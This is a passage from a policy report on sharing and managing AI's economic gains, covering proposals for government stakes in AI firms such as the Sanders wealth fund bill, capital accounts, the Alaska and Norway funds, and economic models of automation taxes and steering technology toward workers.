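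The administration was interested, and NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* described discussions of a plan for companies to give up shares voluntarily, with returns that might pay for a dividend to every household. Anthropic wasn't taking part. The White House had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). In October, newsletter writer Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) still described the fund as an idea in circulation. A deal would probably need an act of Congress.

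The US government already owns parts of other companies. In August 2025 it took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel by converting grants into shares at $20.47 each, Tom's Hardware reports. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400%, but chip stocks in general had also done very well, so the gain is weak evidence of the government's skill as an investor. The government has also taken stakes in US Steel, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, and several rare-earth and quantum computing companies.

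Intel received public money for its shares. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that the government often demanded shares in return for funds that Congress had meant to provide without such conditions. OpenAI, by contrast, is offering its shares without asking for a grant, which raises the question of what it hopes to get in return.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on June 18, 2026. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centers, AI chips and computers, large AI models or advanced robotics, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. This would be very hard for Google because its search engine now uses AI throughout.

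Each company would issue new shares to the fund until the fund held half. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so someone who had owned 10% would then own 5%. The fund would receive half of every class of shares, including those with extra votes, so the Anthropic founders' 50.1% of votes would fall to about 25%.

Seven commissioners would control the fund's votes. The president would choose them from lists that congressional leaders supply, the Senate would have to confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. With half the votes, they could block any ordinary shareholder proposal, but they would need another shareholder's support to pass their own. They would also put directors on each company's board to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Those directors could put these goals ahead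 of profit, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

Payments to the public wouldn't be automatic. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, on direct payments or on needs such as health care and housing. It would have to pass a law to do so.

Companies would keep paying the tax, which Sanders calls "one-time", because whenever they issued shares to new investors or employees, they would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company is worth 100, with the fund and private shareholders owning half each. It raises 10 from new investors to build a data center worth what it costs. The investors and the fund each receive shares worth 10, though the fund pays nothing. The company is now worth 110, so the old shares are worth 90, and the private shareholders' half has fallen from 50 to 45. They break even only if the data center is worth 20,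 twice its cost.

This would discourage investment far more than a cash-flow tax, under which the government pays part of the cost of each project. The fund could remove the problem by buying its new shares at the same price as everyone else, which would require cash, or by letting its stake shrink when a company raises money, which would slowly reduce its influence.

In mid-August the bill had one sponsor and was waiting in the Senate Finance Committee, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50's page *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Democrats' victory in November improves its chances of a hearing, but President Trump, who has shown interest in much smaller stakes, could veto it.

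### Capital accounts

Anthropic would rather give people investments of their own. The US government now deposits $1,000 for every child born from 2025 through 2028 into an account that tracks the country's stock market. Anthropic wants to make these accounts permanent and extend them to young adults starting work and to people in the occupations most exposed to AI. Eventually, everyone of working age would have one. Holders could withdraw money to retrain, move or gain a qualification. AI companies' shares could provide some of the funding.

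These accounts grow slowly. If they earn 5% a year above inflation, $1,000 becomes about $1,280 after five years, $2,410 after 18 and $7,040 after 40. Anthropic admits that the accounts can't make up for permanent job losses that happen soon. But a future Congress would find it harder to take money out of a named person's account than to redirect a national fund. The government also wouldn't have to hold or vote any shares.

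Sanders's bill overstates Anthropic's position by listing the company among the supporters of an AI wealth fund. In the June framework, Anthropic mentions such funds only as one option for a future with record unemployment, and says it isn't ready to advocate any specific policy for that case.

### How much each person would get

The calculation is simple:

yearly payment per person = value of the fund × payout rate / population

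In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates the fund's value from share prices in June 2026. A payout of 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. The smaller stakes the industry has suggested would pay much less. The table uses valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI and $1.1 trillion for Anthropic.

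| What the fund owns | Value of the fund | Yearly payment at 3% | Yearly payment at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | $4 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $98 billion | $9 | $14 |
| 5% of all companies in the Sanders bill | $700 billion | $62 | $103 |
| 50% of all companies in the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $618 | $1,029 |

A payout is sustainable if it doesn't exceed what the fund earns after inflation. If a fund earned 3% a year after inflation and paid out 5%, it would lose about half of its real value in 30 years. AI shares could earn far more, but this isn't guaranteed.

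The fund would also need cash to make the payments. Sanders told reporters that it would come from the companies' dividends, and his bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares. The companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion, because private shareholders own the other half. If Nvidia paid out its entire profit, the fund would receive about $130 billion, or $384 per person. OpenAI has no profit to pay out. Most of the large technology companies are profitable, but they are spending heavily on data centers, so paying such dividends would probably mean building less.

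Even $1,030 is about 2% of the pay of someone who loses a $50,000 job. To pay everyone $10,000 a year at a 5% rate, the fund would need $68 trillion. Sanders estimates that the companies covered by the bill are together worth about $14 trillion, so their value would have to grow almost tenfold for a half stake to be worth $68 trillion.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway set up a fund for its oil revenue in 1990. The fund now has well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Sanders's fund would have about $20,600 per American. Norway's government aims to spend about 3% of its fund each year, or roughly $11,700 per citizen, through the national budget rather than through payments to individuals.

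Alaska pays its residents directly. In the 1970s the state's legislators quickly spent an oil windfall of nearly $900 million, and voters responded by setting up a permanent fund to save part of the revenue. Every resident, including children, has been able to claim a yearly dividend since 1982. The amount varies a lot, with payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025.

Alaska's experience is a warning that residents may get little of a public fund's money directly. The state's fund has over $89 billion, according to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, or about $120,000 per resident. A payout of 5% would be $6,000 each, six times the 2025 dividend. Legislators also use the fund to help pay for the state government, and they decide how much is left for the dividend. Under Sanders's bill, Congress would have the same choice between government spending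 and dividends.

Alaska's dividend had no measurable effect on the share of Alaskans with a job, despite the common worry that people will stop working if they receive money for nothing. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) tested this by comparing the state with a "synthetic" Alaska, a combination of other states weighted to resemble the real one before the dividend began. The share of Alaskans in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Some people may have cut their hours, while others may have taken a part-time job when they would otherwise not have worked.

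Studies of lottery winners imply that the dividend should have reduced employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think Alaskans prevented this drop by spending the money locally, which created jobs, but they have only indirect evidence. Their explanation also might not apply to an AI dividend. Alaska's fund earns most of its money outside the state, so the dividend adds to local spending, whereas payments from American AI companies would partly come out of other Americans' investment income.

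The average Alaskan family received about $3,900 a year. That is close to what Sanders's fund would pay a family of four, so the study is good evidence that a dividend of this size wouldn't cause many people to quit their jobs. It isn't enough to determine what a payment large enough to live on would do, and basic income trials offer better evidence on that.

Alaska's dividend is popular. In a 2017 survey of Alaskans, 40% said it had made quite a bit or a great deal of difference to their lives, and 20% said it had made none. 55% said it had no effect on work, 21% said it had a positive effect and 16% said it had a negative one. The survey is only a rough guide to what Americans would think of public stakes in AI companies, because Alaskans already had the dividend and it didn't require anyone to give up shares.

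Norway and Alaska were entitled to revenue from oil under land and sea they controlled, and an oil field can't move abroad. But a government that wants half of OpenAI has to take it from people who paid for it, and much of the company's value depends on researchers who can leave. Zuckerman also reports that economists warn the United States, which runs a deficit, would have to borrow to buy such assets.

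More importantly, the two funds turned income from a single risky commodity into shares in thousands of companies. New oil revenue fell from 12.2% of the Alaskan fund's value in 1982 to 0.6% in 2016, so the dividend no longer depends much on the oil price. Sanders's fund would instead keep its AI shares, so it would remain tied to one industry.

### Can the government take the shares?

The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional. They could argue that it takes private property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires, or that it is a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The bill uses the label "excise tax", meaning a tax on an activity, to avoid that rule, but courts consider what a tax does as well as its name. The American Action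 Forum, a center-right policy group, objects that the bill would override company bylaws and the board or shareholder votes normally held before a company issues shares.

A smaller stake without control would be easier to defend. The Financial Express describes two law professors' proposal for a tax that companies would pay in stock, without giving the government a controlling stake. Companies could also give up shares voluntarily, but their directors might then have to convince a court that a $43 billion gift was reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues' legal argument wouldn't help them much, because it relies on the cost being unlikely to arise. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably find the gift easier to justify than Nvidia would, because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit.

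Critics quoted by The Center Square predict that the bill would drive AI companies abroad. The bill tries to prevent this by treating a company that moves as American if its managers and a significant part of its business stay in the United States. That would make it hard for OpenAI to escape by changing its address. But researchers could start their next company in London or Singapore, with funding from investors who don't want to give up half of it when it succeeds. In the earlier example of ten start-ups, investors put in 1,000 and got back 1,100 from the only one that survived. If the fund took half of that company, they would get back 550. If it took 5%, they would get back 1,045, which might slightly reduce investment but would still leave them a profit.

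### If AI share prices fall

Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. If AI shares lost 60% of their value, the fund would shrink from $7 trillion to $2.8 trillion and the yearly payment from $1,030 to about $410. The loss would hurt families and public programs that had come to rely on the money.

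A crash is plausible. The Congressional Research Service compares the AI boom with the railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com bubble, when investors were right about the technology but paid too much for it. It also reports that eight large companies with significant AI businesses make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, an index of the largest US-listed companies. In a crash, Americans' pensions would therefore lose value along with the fund. The capital accounts would too, although the accounts would also hold companies that have little to do with AI.

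One advantage of holding mostly AI shares is that the fund will pay most when people need it most, if AI companies become hugely profitable by replacing workers. This depends on the gains going to AI companies and not to other businesses that use AI. A fund that owned shares across the whole economy would gain in either case, and it would be less exposed to a crash in AI stocks.

A fund of this kind cannot quickly replace a lost wage. It pays everyone the same amount, so most of the money goes to people who still have their jobs. It is better suited to a fall in labor's share of income over decades, as long as the government starts early and lets the fund grow. A fund that began after AI companies had become enormously valuable would have to take much more from their owners to pay the same dividend.

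### Owning the companies it regulates

A government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to hold back one of the company's models. If a delay for safety reasons cut the company's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $4 billion and a 50% stake about $43 billion. Taxes create a similar conflict, since a government that takes 21% of profits also gains when profits rise. But that tax applies to every profitable company, including newcomers, whereas shares in a few established companies give the government a reason to protect them from competitors.

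Supporters see public ownership as a way to gain more control over AI companies. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends government stakes for their "civic dividends" as well as their financial ones. Sanders wants the public to be able to stop harmful decisions, such as ones that would destroy many jobs. His commissioners would have the votes to try, and their mandate includes safety. But Congress would have a conflict of interest, because it would write the safety laws while spending the fund's money. A 5% stake without board seats would still create some of that conflict and would give the public almost no control.

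The companies may be among the main winners. News of OpenAI's offer came within a week of Washington delaying one of the company's models. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to gain the administration's favor. Zuckerman suggests that the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Tech Policy Press calls OpenAI's policy paper a "policymercial", meaning marketing presented as policy.

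A company's owners can gain from giving away 5% of it if the government's goodwill raises the company's value by at least 5.3%, for example because approvals come faster or investors expect a rescue in a crisis. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for one with other money. A law that took the same percentage from every large AI company, and kept the agency that approves models separate from the fund, would leave less room to trade shares for favorable treatment than private talks between one company and the president.

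## Slowing or redirecting automation

A public stake in AI companies shares out the gains from automation, but it doesn't change how much companies automate or what kind of AI they buy. A government that wants to slow or redirect automation needs a reason to think the market produces too much of it or the wrong kind, because cutting costs is usually good for the economy. Economists have suggested several reasons, but most justify only a small tax on automation that ends after a few decades.

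### The layoff trap

A company that replaces a worker with AI saves her wage, but she then has less to spend, and some of the lost spending would have gone to the company's competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas work out what happens when every company in an industry ignores its competitors' losses.

In their model, N identical firms share an industry's sales equally. A firm that automates a task saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. The industry loses l in sales because the displaced worker spends less, but the firm itself loses only l/N. Each further task is harder to automate, so the cost of fitting AI into the business rises by k × a, where a is the share of tasks the firm has already automated. The firm stops when the next task would bring it nothing:

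s − l/N − k × a = 0, so a = (s − l/N) / k

If the firms could choose one rate together, they would count the whole loss, and the best rate would be (s − l) / k. The difference between the two rates is the excess:

excess automation = l × (1 − 1/N) / k

Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3, so s is 0.7. A displaced worker gets back 30% of her lost pay from a new job or benefits, so her income falls by 0.7. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so l is half of that loss, or 0.35. Let k be 1. The table shows profits and workers' income for every 100 the industry used to pay in wages.

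| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Excess | Change in profits | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | None | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| 4 | 61% | 26 points | +2.7 | 57.1 |
| Very many | 70% | 35 points | 0 | 51.0 |

If there is only one firm, it bears the whole loss of sales, so it stops automating at 35%. With a very large number of firms, automation leaves profits unchanged because lost sales and the cost of installing AI offset all the savings on wages.

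The firms can't solve this by agreeing to limit automation. If four firms all automate only 35%, each gains 6.1. One that breaks the agreement and automates 61% gains 9.6, while the other three are left with 3.8. If the others are already automating 61%, a firm that stays at 35% loses 0.8. Automating more is the better choice whatever the others do, so even a firm that understands the problem will add to it.

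This complicates the case for competition among businesses that use AI, as distinct from those that sell it. Breaking up a dominant insurer might lead the resulting companies to pass their savings on to customers, but it might also lead the industry to lay off more people.

### Why the tax has to fall on each task

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies and find that only a tax on each automated task eliminates all the excess automation. The tax must equal the loss that a firm causes its competitors by automating the task, l × (1 − 1/N), where l is the loss across all firms and N is the number of firms. With four firms, the tax is about 0.26 per task, and each firm stops after automating 35% of its tasks.

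A universal basic income pays people the same whether or not a firm automates its next task, so it doesn't affect the firm's decision. A tax on profits doesn't either. If the government takes 40%, the firm keeps 60% of its profit whatever it chooses, so the most profitable choice before tax is also the most profitable after tax.

Giving workers a share of profits helps a little, because they spend some of the money in the industry. Even if the four firms gave all their profits to workers, they would still automate 56% of tasks. Retraining helps more. If it cut displaced workers' pay loss from 70% to 35%, excess automation would fall from 26 percentage points to 13. Firms would automate slightly more, but more of that automation would be worthwhile.

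The tax could pay for the retraining, and the correct tax would fall as displaced workers found better jobs. Even a tax of half the correct size would recover three quarters of the profits that firms lose through excess automation, provided the government returned the revenue to those firms.

A retention credit, which pays employers for each job they keep, isn't among the six policies, but it would affect the same decision. Losing a credit of 0.26 would discourage a firm from automating a task as much as paying a tax of 0.26. But for every 100 of original wages, the tax would raise about 9 for the government, while the credit would cost it about 17. About 60% of the credit would go to jobs that the four firms would have kept anyway. A credit only for jobs at risk would be cheaper, but it would give employers a reason to describe all their jobs as at risk.

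### How much depends on the assumptions

The basic model holds wages fixed, but layoffs push wages down, which makes people cheaper compared with AI. If the wage fell from 1 to 0.5, the saving on each task would be 0.2 and the lost sales 0.175. By the same formula, four firms would automate 16% of tasks when 2.5% would be best for them jointly. This excess is half as large as before. It disappears only if the wage falls to about 0.33, which is barely above the cost of AI and would leave even people with jobs poor.

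The model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. The four firms automate 61% of tasks under this assumption, but would automate 59% if owners spent 30% of their profits on those products and 56% if they spent half. The excess automation shrinks in both cases but does not disappear.

Other assumptions matter more. The model has only one industry, but owners may spend the rest of their money in other industries or on new data centers. A central bank can also cut interest rates when total spending falls. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect a model with several industries to show a larger problem, since layoffs in one would reduce spending in all, but owners' spending would reach the other industries too.

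Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's claim that excess automation harms everybody also leaves out prices. Firms in the basic model produce the same amount however many people they lay off, so their prices fall when spending falls. Customers gain from the lower prices, but comparing profits and wages in dollars misses that gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this when they extend the model to AI that increases output. The model is therefore better evidence that competition can wipe out an industry's gains from automation than that it makes the whole country poorer.

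The result reverses if displaced workers move to better-paid jobs. Firms then automate too little, because most of the workers' extra spending goes to competitors, and the right policy is to subsidize automation. Data center construction could create better-paid jobs, but people who lost their jobs in past waves of displacement usually suffered large, lasting losses.

The clearest sign of the trap would be falling profits in a crowded industry, such as customer support, that was laying off staff. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement hasn't been large or fast enough to test this.

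### Workers who need time

The case for slowing automation doesn't depend on lost sales. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, start from the fact that displaced workers often can't borrow. Suppose that automating an office a year later would give its clerks 10 more this year and 12 less next year, because the economy would grow more slowly. Someone who can borrow at 10% would refuse, since 12 next year is worth about 11 today. A clerk who is behind on her rent and can't get a loan might gladly accept. Her employer compares present and future profits at the market interest rate, so it automates immediately. (The numbers are invented.)

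Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to US wages by occupation since 1980. In the model, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, half of the automation takes 22 years instead of 16. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of a 0.80% rise in their spending, while other workers lose the equivalent of 0.19% and new generations 0.08%. To help displaced workers as much without the tax, the government would have to give them about $20,000 each on average, and it wouldn't need the tax if it could do that cheaply.

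Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, studied the automation of routine jobs such as data entry and welding. Only about 2.7% of the affected workers moved to other kinds of work each year, so three quarters were still in routine jobs after a decade. Their incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that a tax on automation of 7.5–10% between 1985 and 1995, phased down to 1% by 2020, would have prevented the harm to these workers.

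They also found that slower technological progress would have brought no overall gain, even without a tax. To see why, suppose AI does a task for 50 and a tax of 5 raises the price to 55. Companies that still use AI pay the 5 to the government, which can give it to the public. If researchers had instead produced a worse AI that cost 55 to run, companies would pay the same price, but the extra 5 would go on electricity and chips. The argument for a temporary tax therefore doesn't justify holding back research, at least as a way of protecting workers.

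Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, focus on people who chose their occupation before robots arrived and are too old to change. They recommend a tax on robots of 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second and 1% in the third. The tax then falls to zero, because by then the last of these workers have retired and younger people have chosen their occupations knowing about robots.

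In this model, the government shouldn't simply send routine workers money, because tax officials can see how much people earn but not how much they could earn. If payments to low earners are generous, a well-paid engineer can cut her hours and collect them too. A robot tax narrows the gap between routine workers' pay and everyone else's, which makes working less to qualify less attractive. Bill Gates supports a robot tax for a different reason, to replace lost taxes on wages. That isn't necessary in this model, because total tax revenue rises with automation.

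Costinot and Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2018) bases a robot tax on estimates of how robots have changed the pay of richer and poorer workers, without detailed assumptions about how factories work. MIT News' *Should we tax robots?* gives their recommended rate as 1–3.7% of a robot's value. They want to reduce inequality, not just to ease a transition, so the tax has no fixed end date. The rate may still fall as robots spread, because each additional robot may have less effect on inequality.

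| Study | Main reason for the tax | Size | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Lost sales at competing firms | About 26% of the wage in the example with four firms | Until displaced workers earn as much as before |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow | 5%, rising to 7% | Near zero by year 25 |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Workers move to new jobs slowly | 7.5–10% | A decade, then down to 1% by year 35 |
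| Guerreiro and colleagues | Older workers can't change occupation | 7%, then 3%, then 1% | Three decades |
| Costinot and Werning | Robots increase inequality | 1–3.7% | No fixed end, but may fall |

The other taxes are percentages of the cost of the machines, and on that basis the 26% tax would be about 88% of AI's cost. But it comes from illustrative numbers, whereas the smaller taxes come from models fitted to past data.

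Those data describe machines that spread over decades. If AI displaces as many people in five years, more of them will be looking for work at once, and the best tax might be higher and end sooner. AI may also be so cheap that a small tax makes no difference. In the earlier example, where AI does a task for 5 and a worker costs 100, a 10% tax raises the price of AI to 5.50, and the employer still switches. The tax would have to reach 1,900% to keep the worker in her job. Small taxes delay automation only where AI is barely cheaper than a person, and delay costs the economy least in those cases.

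A less controversial first step is to stop favoring machines in the tax code. Beraja and Zorzi note that US taxes on capital already favor automation. Payroll taxes can have the same effect. If a worker's pay is 100 and software that does the same job costs 105, the 7.65% US employer payroll tax raises the cost of the worker to 107.65, so the employer buys the software even though it uses more resources. Representative Greg Casar similarly argued in The American Prospect that the tax system rewards automation because it taxes wages but not AI. However, part of the payroll tax buys the worker a pension, so it isn't purely a penalty for employing her.

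### Steering research toward workers

Governments can also try to influence which technologies developers create. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) calls this steering and examines when it works better than redistributing money afterward.

Suppose a company can develop either of two AI systems. System A would produce 110, with 50 going to workers and 60 to owners. System B would produce 108, with 60 going to workers and 48 to owners. The market chooses A. If the government can move money from owners to workers without waste, it should accept A and transfer 11, which leaves workers with 61 and owners with 49. Both groups are better off than with B. But if a third of the money is lost to administration and tax avoidance, giving workers 10 costs owners 15. Workers then have 60, as they would with B, but owners have only 45. Steering is therefore worth more in a country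 whose safety net works badly. (The numbers are invented.)

Korinek and Stiglitz find that the benefits of steering technology grow at first as labor becomes less valuable, but decline beyond a critical threshold. If workers earn 60 out of an output of 100, technology that raises their pay by 10% gives them 6 more. If they earn only 10 out of an output of 300, the same 10% raise gives them 1 more, while a 5% tax on the owners' 290 would raise 14.50. Beyond the threshold, the best policy relies more on redistribution and increasingly steers technology toward improving people's lives directly instead of raising their productivity.

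In an earlier version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) derive a rule for taxing or subsidizing research. The government should favor a technology more if it raises the pay of poorer people, and less if it sacrifices a lot of output. Surprisingly, better machines can help workers more than tools that make workers faster. In a bakery that needs one baker for each oven, a tool that lets each baker run two ovens leaves half the bakers idle until the owner buys more ovens. If better ovens become cheap and the owner buys twice as many, she needs twice as many bakers. The effect on workers also depends heavily on whether customers buy more when the price falls. If they don't, the bakery sells the same amount of bread with fewer people.

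They also show that a firm may choose an inefficient technology because it weakens its workers' bargaining position. For example, a machine might cost 2 more than the staff it replaces but let the firm cut the remaining workers' pay by 5, since it can now threaten to replace them too. The firm gains 3, even though the extra 2 spent on the machine is wasted. This is one of the clearest cases in which market incentives push technology in the wrong direction, and that judgment doesn't depend on a preference for equality.

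In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek lists practical ways to steer AI, including lower taxes on labor, public research grants that take jobs into account, and a say for workers when their employer chooses new technology. He presents steering mainly as a way to gain time, since machines may eventually do almost everything for less than it costs to keep a person alive.

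### Which AI helps workers

Steering automation requires officials to know which technologies are good for workers. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define pro-worker technology as technology that makes people's skills more valuable by expanding what they can do. They conclude that only technology that creates new tasks clearly qualifies.

| What the technology does | Example | Value of workers' skills | Labor share |
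|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Hardly changes |
| Improves existing machines | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Hardly changes |
| Automates tasks | A robot installs the cables | Falls | Falls |
| Lets less expert people do experts' work | A blood oximeter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Could rise or fall |
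| Creates new tasks | Fiber-optic networks need skilled installers | Rises | Rises |

A tool that makes electricians faster may not raise their pay, because the price of their work can fall by more than their output rises. New tasks avoid this problem because they create demand for skills that few people have yet. More than 60% of US workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that didn't exist in 1940.

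Acemoglu and colleagues describe three hypothetical AI tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn about $79,000 a year in the United States. The first gives such detailed instructions that anyone can do the job, so airlines stop paying for expertise. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults, but it also lets beginners compete with experienced colleagues. The third is the only one that clearly helps workers, because it trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, where there is new work and hardly anyone to do it.

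The real examples are less clear-cut. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, has an assistant that reportedly halves the time engineers need for maintenance reports, but nobody has measured its effect on their pay. Patent examiners in the United States use an AI search tool, which Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call pro-worker. If it only lets examiners do the same work faster, the patent office may need fewer of them. The best evidence comes from a Chinese delivery platform that added a voice chatbot for couriers with impaired hearing, who had struggled to phone customers. Their customer ratings caught up with those of other couriers, whom they went on to outperform. Those couriers benefited, but their case doesn't show that AI will create new occupations on a large scale.

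Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why companies might neglect pro-worker tools. Managers may prefer automation because it weakens unions, and many AI developers see replacing human abilities as their field's highest goal. Pro-worker tools may also be less profitable or not work well enough yet, though they doubt this is the full explanation. They admit that their impression of where the money goes is informal.

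The economist Joshua Gans thinks their definition is confused. Skills are valuable partly because they are scarce, so a technology that gives more people a skill may reduce its price. Schools do this too, he points out, and nobody calls universal education anti-worker. He also complains that the recommended policies, such as more competition and fewer occupational licenses, don't obviously address a failure in the market for AI.

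His comparison with education is hard to answer if "pro-worker" means "good for workers as a whole". Acemoglu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a technology that helps some workers without hurting others, and they don't oppose every technology that falls short of that. Korinek and Stiglitz's 2021 paper, for example, treats satellite navigation as friendly to labor because it lets people without local knowledge work as drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues refuse to call app-based ride-hailing pro-worker because it destroyed the value of taxi drivers' knowledge and lowered their wages. Both descriptions are accurate, so a government that wanted to steer technology would have to decide whether new drivers or existing ones mattered more.

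### Counting automated tasks

A tax on each automated task would require companies to count those tasks, which they don't do now. Officials might count layoffs instead, but a bank that lays off 40 of its 100 clerks may have lost customers, moved work abroad or closed a branch. A new competitor that opened with 20 clerks and a lot of AI would owe nothing because it laid off nobody, although it may have caused the bank's layoffs. A tax based on layoffs would therefore favor new firms and encourage existing ones to shrink by not replacing people who leave.

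Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax officials could combine payroll records with records of companies' AI purchases. That might work for industries with standard jobs, such as call centers, but it would be far harder for a law firm where AI does part of everyone's work. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also treats how to define AI actors and activities as a persistent question.

A tax on tokens is easier to collect but less precise, because it applies to an AI assistant that helps an electrician as well as to a system that replaces a call center. It could even discourage the tools that help workers most, if those tools need longer conversations than fully automated systems do.

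### Delay, foreign rivals and bad choices

Slower automation makes customers wait longer for cheaper goods, and some of the losses are permanent. If a hospital is delayed in buying a system that speeds up diagnosis, patients who die in the meantime never benefit from it. The models count lost output, but they cover average wages and spending, so they capture little about particular uses like this. A government could exempt medicine, but every other industry would then argue for an exemption too.

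The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) argues that a robot tax would discourage both employers and workers from adapting. The optimal-tax studies partly account for this objection. Lehr and Restrepo phase out their tax faster if it makes people slower to change jobs, and Guerreiro and colleagues end theirs so that young people still have a reason to learn other skills. A promise to end the tax would be hard to keep, because in Guerreiro and colleagues' model each new government would benefit from extending it to help the routine workers of its day. If young people expect this, fewer will learn other skills.

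Foreign competition is a bigger problem for work that can move abroad. If a country taxes automated call centers, its companies can hire one in another country, and the country loses the jobs and the tax revenue. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest a charge at the border, like those some governments plan or use for carbon emissions. Customs officers can weigh imported steel and estimate the emissions from making it, but they can't easily tell whether a person or a machine in another country answered the phone. A tax would be less likely to push work abroad in industries that have to be near their customers, such as shops and restaurants.

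Governments may also support the wrong technologies, because the same software can help or harm workers depending on how an employer uses it. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an AI assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their tasks with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two are technically similar and differ mainly in what the employer wants. A government that subsidized the cleaners' assistant could therefore end up paying for software used to monitor workers.

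The government can steer automation more easily where it is already the customer. It pays for much of health care and education, so it can ask for tools that help nurses and teachers without having to judge the whole AI market. Almost 80% of US patent examiners had used one of their office's AI search features by June 2024. The government could track whether these tools improve examiners' work or only reduce the number of examiners, and use the results to write its next contract. Taxing workers and machines equally also wouldn't require the government to guess which inventions will succeed.

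### Measures so far

Existing measures are narrow. According to Beraja and Zorzi, South Korea reduced its tax credits for investment in automation, Nevada imposed an excise tax on autonomous vehicles, and Geneva's parliament proposed a tax on automated cashiers. South Korea's change only made a subsidy smaller, though it is often called a robot tax. MIT News reports that the European Union considered a robot tax but didn't enact one.

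US Senate Democrats proposed a robot tax in a 2025 report, warning that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million US jobs in a decade. That October, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a robot tax bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders plans 'robot tax' legislation to save jobs from AI* (2025).

Casar's token tax, in the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), is partly meant to slow automation. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) says it would help cancel out the tax break for automating a job. At its starting rate of 3%, it would cancel very little of that break. When AI that costs $5 replaces a worker who earns $100, the employer saves $7.65 in payroll tax and pays $0.15 in token tax. Even if the AI cost $90, the token tax would be only $2.70.

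Other bills would mostly collect information or pay for training:

- The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make large companies and federal agencies report layoffs related to AI, according to Office of Rep. Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026).
- The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would track such layoffs, improve official job forecasts and study rapid retraining, Fortune (2026) reports.
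- A proposal from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give companies a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year.

The training credit is the closest of these to a retention credit, but it rewards spending on courses, not the number of jobs a company keeps. An employer would have to spend about $8,300 on one person to receive the full credit.

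GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, as several bills in Congress would require. An employer that expects a tax or bad publicity will blame the economy, and one that wants to impress investors may credit AI. Better data would still help, because even a modest tax on automation would require evidence of which jobs AI is replacing and how quickly the people who lose them recover.

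## Supporting workers who lose their jobs or income

A tax on automation can delay layoffs, but some people will still lose their jobs. A government can help them by replacing part of their lost pay, topping up their wages if they take a lower-paying job, paying for training, sending everyone cash, or hiring them directly. How much each option helps a worker depends heavily on whether she finds another job.

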